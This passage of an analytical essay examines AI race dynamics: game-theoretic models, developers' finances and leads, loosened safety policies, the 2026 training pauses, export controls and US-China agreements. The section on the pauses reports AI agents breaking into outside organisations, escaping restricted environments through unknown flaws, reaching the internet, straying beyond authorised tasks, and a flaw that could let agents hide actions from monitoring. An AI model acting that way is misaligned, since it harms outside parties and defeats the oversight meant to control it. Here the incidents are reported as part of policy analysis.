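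In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander considers the case in which AI is no more important than electricity or cars. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, but that hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country has electricity today.

A temporary lead can still matter if war breaks out before others catch up. The American car industry was far ahead for decades, and in the Second World War the American army used trucks while the German army often relied on horses. But Germany also had a smaller industrial base and too little oil, so an early lead in car technology might not have helped it much.

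The stronger reply is that AI might speed up its own development. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close, which never happened with electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, so the country that won the race might have no advantage to use.

### Whose victory would be safer

A competitor that trusts itself more than it trusts its rival to deploy AGI safely has an additional reason to race. In Tan's model, this belief raises the player's expected gain from moving first by D multiplied by the difference between its estimates of the two players' chances of safe deployment. With a D of 100, a player who gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70% expects to gain an extra 10 from moving first. Because this extra gain grows with D, a worse disaster makes racing more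 attractive. Both players can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing would make a careful developer less careful. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if a developer would fall too far behind by stopping when a system fails them.

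Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need AI's help to make still more advanced systems safe. They may well be right about the technical work. But the winner would also have to keep AGI out of the wrong hands and persuade the loser, who would be in the position of Tingley's player B, not to start a preventive war. Laws and treaties take time to negotiate, and better AI may not shorten that time much.

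A large lead could also give a country the slack to take precautions, as it does in Armstrong's model. A country might race first and slow down once it was safely ahead. For this to work, the rival must not speed up in response, and the leader must be willing to slow down when the prize seems close.

### Racing early to prevent a later race

Some people accept that races are dangerous and still want to start one early. If a worse race is bound to come, it may be better to win now, while there are few competitors and hardware limits what a badly designed system can do. A strong early leader might also discourage others from entering, as the incumbent's cash reserves did in the price war. The leader might not have to build the most dangerous systems, as long as rivals believed it could build them faster than anyone else.

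Suppose an early race between two countries has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, while a later race among many has a 30% chance. If the later race is only 50% likely to happen, waiting carries a 15% risk. Racing early lowers this to 10% if the winner is certain to prevent the later race. But if the winner has only an even chance of preventing it, the total risk is about 17%, which is worse than waiting. With these numbers, racing early is safer only if the winner has at least a 63% chance of preventing the later race.

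The nuclear example gives little reason for confidence that an early lead will deter or stop rivals. The United States had the bomb first and the world's largest economy, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Some have argued that it could have done so by using its early advantage more forcefully, but this is disputed. An impressive early success may also spur rivals on, as when the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to expand its own space programme.

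## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

An AI developer can get slack from money, which lets it keep going while it earns less than its rivals, or from a lead, which lets it lose some time and still be in front. The main American developers differ greatly in how much money they have, but none seems to stay far ahead for long.

### Who can afford to wait

Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion. The next table compares the companies' operating results, which leave out taxes and most gains and losses on investments.

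| Developer | Operating result | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $129 billion profit in 2025 | Audited |
| Meta | $83 billion profit in 2025 | Audited |
| Anthropic | $8.1 billion loss in 2025 | From a share prospectus, which must include audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic | $0.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 | From the same prospectus, but half-year figures need no audit |
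| OpenAI | $7.8 billion loss in the first half of 2025 | Unaudited, from press reports |

In October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Some headlines made its position look much worse than the table does, because they reported a net loss that was mostly a non-cash charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the net loss for the first half of the year at $80.7 billion, about five times the company's revenue. The non-cash charge made up $72.4 billion of that, according to the Financial Express in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It arose because investors held notes and similar claims that they could exchange for shares, and these became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of how long Anthropic could survive a bad year.

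At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then expected about $79.4 billion from its share sale in November, and a group of technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Together, these amounts total roughly $237 billion, ignoring what it earned or spent in between.

Its obligations are even larger. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $237 billion would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, but only about a quarter of the total.

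These contracts reduce the company's slack. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a developer could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that arrived a year late. Anthropic can probably withstand a few weeks without training, since customers keep paying for the models it already sells, but a year in which rivals had clearly better models would be much harder to withstand.

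The price of outside money can also change quickly. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026). A month later, on its first day of trading, the company was again worth about $2 trillion. Even Meta, despite its large profits, was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

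Anthropic's managers have some protection from impatient shareholders. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, so other shareholders can't easily dismiss the managers for going slowly. They can still refuse to buy more shares, much as the investor in Bolton and Scharfstein's model can refuse to fund a second year.

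### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. Open models are those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Since most open models came from developers other than the leader, another developer had usually caught up with the leading model within about three months of its release.

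In early 2026, Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

These estimates are rough and may not describe the newest models. They cover only released systems, so a company could have a much larger lead with models it hasn't released. Followers may do better on public tests than in practical work, which would make them look closer than they are. But if the estimates are about right, the leader could pause for several weeks and probably stay in front. It would fall behind if it paused for a year, which is several times the length of its lead.

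### Whether the richest developers are the most careful

The available evidence suggests that lack of money is not the main obstacle to caution. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. If money were the main obstacle, Google and Meta should have received the highest grades.

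An ordering of four companies is weak evidence. The grades also depended on what the companies chose to publish, and the institute has its own view of how dangerous AI is. Still, there are other signs that wealth did not make Google patient. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the document describing the model's safety tests.

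Google did not risk bankruptcy on either occasion, but it could lose part of its search business to a better chatbot. A competitor may race to protect something valuable even when its survival is not at stake, as the structural biologists did. The companies' aims also differ. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to give safety more weight, so Anthropic may be more careful than Meta despite having less slack.

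### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety rules have gradually made more allowance for its competitors. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small.

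Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered the danger serious and had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reasons closely followed the logic of a race. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that one company could not reach some of the highest levels of protection alone. For example, it would probably need a government's help to keep its models safe from the most capable states.

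In Armstrong's model, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be and still win. The new policy makes something similar a rule by tying restraint to a significant lead. If Epoch's estimate of about three months is right, that condition will rarely be met, because a company three months ahead might not call its lead significant and a company in second place could not claim one. Under the policy, a company therefore commits to the least restraint when the race is close.

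One defence of the change is that a promise a company would break under pressure protects nobody, so it may be better to admit this in advance. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them. These give outsiders something to check, though they don't oblige the company to stop. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become expensive. The race account predicts the same policy under either explanation, so the policy can't show which is correct.

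OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set itself several conditions:

- It must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed.
- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
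- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards at a more protective level than its rival's.

Much like developer A in the stag hunt, OpenAI reasons that an extra precaution prevents less harm once a rival has released a dangerous system. This may be true of each decision separately, but if several companies each agreed to stay only slightly safer than the least careful one, they could all end up near its level.

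Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its parent company earns more than enough to pay for the safeguards, so a lack of money cannot be the main reason for this clause. The three companies seem more worried about losing their position, or about making a sacrifice that achieves little.

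### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their most important work. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

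| Developer | What it stopped | Length | What happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same break-in |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests |
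| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during the August pause. During the September pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network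 restrictions.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these decisions hurt the developers competitively. Two weeks and 11 days add up to 25 days, a little over a quarter of the three months open models typically took to catch up. Other research also continued during the August pause, and customers could still use existing models. The shelved release is the clearest sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a new product it had planned to sell. But GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model OpenAI had only begun to release in September, so a delay probably hurt the company less than having no new model at all.

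Armstrong's model can explain these pauses, because even a small lead gives the leader some room for safety. The pauses don't fit a simple race account, in which every developer skips any precaution that slows it down. An 11-day pause is roughly what one would expect from a developer with a few weeks of slack, but also from a company that had just discovered an urgent security problem and would have stopped to fix it even if it had no competitors.

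Fear of liability is another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents had damaged an outside company, and the Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that kept training without changes after such incidents would have been in a weak legal position if they happened again. Advocacy groups were also suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that the developers had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Safety is less of a sacrifice when a developer has to pay for accidents, although damages can't make a developer bear the full cost of a disaster it would not survive.

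The timing of the pauses matters more than their length. Each halt in training followed an incident, whereas models of AI races are mostly about precautions that a developer takes before anything goes wrong. OpenAI came closer to taking such a precaution when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of internal tests. None of the pauses in the table involved a developer stopping for months before any accident while it could see a rival overtaking it, which would be stronger evidence against the race account.

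A rival can also find it hard to tell when a pause has ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so anyone who relied on the announcement would have believed for three weeks that training was still paused. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this kind of lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

The repairs are difficult to verify. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not confirmed the fixes.

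### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes Amodei's claim that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. No company has that much slack if its rivals usually catch up within months, so Amodei's argument depends on several developers slowing down together.

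He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company could carry out this proposal alone more easily than the other two, because evaluators need not slow it down. Evaluators could also help with the other two proposals by showing rivals whether a company was holding back its development.

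Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, such as ways to verify an agreement. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

Expressions of support cost very little, but they could still matter if the companies are in a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma.

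After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei made a stronger promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and that its stronger finances made it more determined.

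This is financial slack, and a company with more cash can plausibly refuse a rushed release more easily. But the February policy made a delay depend on a significant lead, while the November promise had no such condition. If Anthropic were level with a rival and unsure whether its next model was safe, the two statements could require different decisions. Investors may also add pressure, since they bought shares expecting Anthropic to grow.

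Some critics of slowing down AI development warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, having fewer developers makes the race safer. If the model is right, a rule that keeps out new competitors might both reduce the danger and enrich the incumbents, so evidence of profit would not show that the rule had failed.

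ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can sometimes wait without an agreement, but it gives less support to the idea that companies could each wait a year or two, the kind of delay Amodei had in mind. A month earlier, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg had called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

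The American government has mostly described AI as a race that it intends to win. Its 2025 plan described the country as being in a race for "global dominance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026 President Donald Trump took a more cautious step by ordering a voluntary system under which the government could examine advanced models before release. He still rejects a slowdown. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the technology was almost completely good but had some bad elements, and he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

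### Export controls as a source of slack

Another way to gain slack is to hold a rival back. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that democracies should deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them. This could delay China by a few years and give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

However, this buffer would belong to the country and not to any one company. If export controls increased the American lead over China from seven months to two years, OpenAI could delay a model for a year without falling behind China, but Anthropic or Google might overtake it within three months. The American companies could use the national lead for safety only if something made all of them slow down.

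The government would also have to want to use the lead this way. If it uses controls to stay ahead but opposes any limit on the speed of AI development at home, the controls lengthen the lead without making anybody more careful. They could still be useful to their supporters, many of whom mainly want to keep the Chinese government or army from getting powerful AI.

Controls may also persuade China that America intends to dominate it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. China could respond to a shortage of chips by investing more in its own, so the controls might gain time now but lead to a stronger and more hostile competitor later. How much time they gain is uncertain, since a country can partly make up for scarce chips with better algorithms.

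The United States continued to restrict chip sales to China while the two countries talked about safety. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the chip restrictions as a source of new friction before the meeting.

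Xi has instead promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. In Gan's model, ideal openness would slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. The laboratories would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan cautions that real releases come late and leave some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, so a government that wants to preserve a national lead has a strong reason to oppose such openness.

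### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. It fills one page and is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons
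- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- review by a committee of the board

Gan observes that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the Accord would not slow the race because each laboratory would still gain as much by going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to put more effort into safety. The audits might also find the kind of security weakness that OpenAI discovered only after an incident.

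The companies later agreed to some dates. The White House announced the timetable after they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by the end of 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

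A company that missed these dates would face embarrassment and perhaps stricter rules, but the Accord itself sets no penalty. It also doesn't help the companies slow down together. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. If it did, a careful company would no longer have to worry that a rival was saving money by skipping its audits, though a rival could still pass the same audits and move faster.

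### What the United States and China have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts they published. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due in November. Neither account mentions a limit on training, computing power or capability.

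If an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick warning through the channel might prevent the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. Bessent said either side should be able to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving its models. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

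At Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

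These commitments concern how the countries use AI and what they tell each other, so a government could keep all of them and still develop AI as fast as possible. Rivals would also find it much harder to check the human role in military decisions than to check the battleships covered by the Washington Naval Treaty. A country could give an AI system control of a weapon by changing its software, and its rival might learn of it only in a war.
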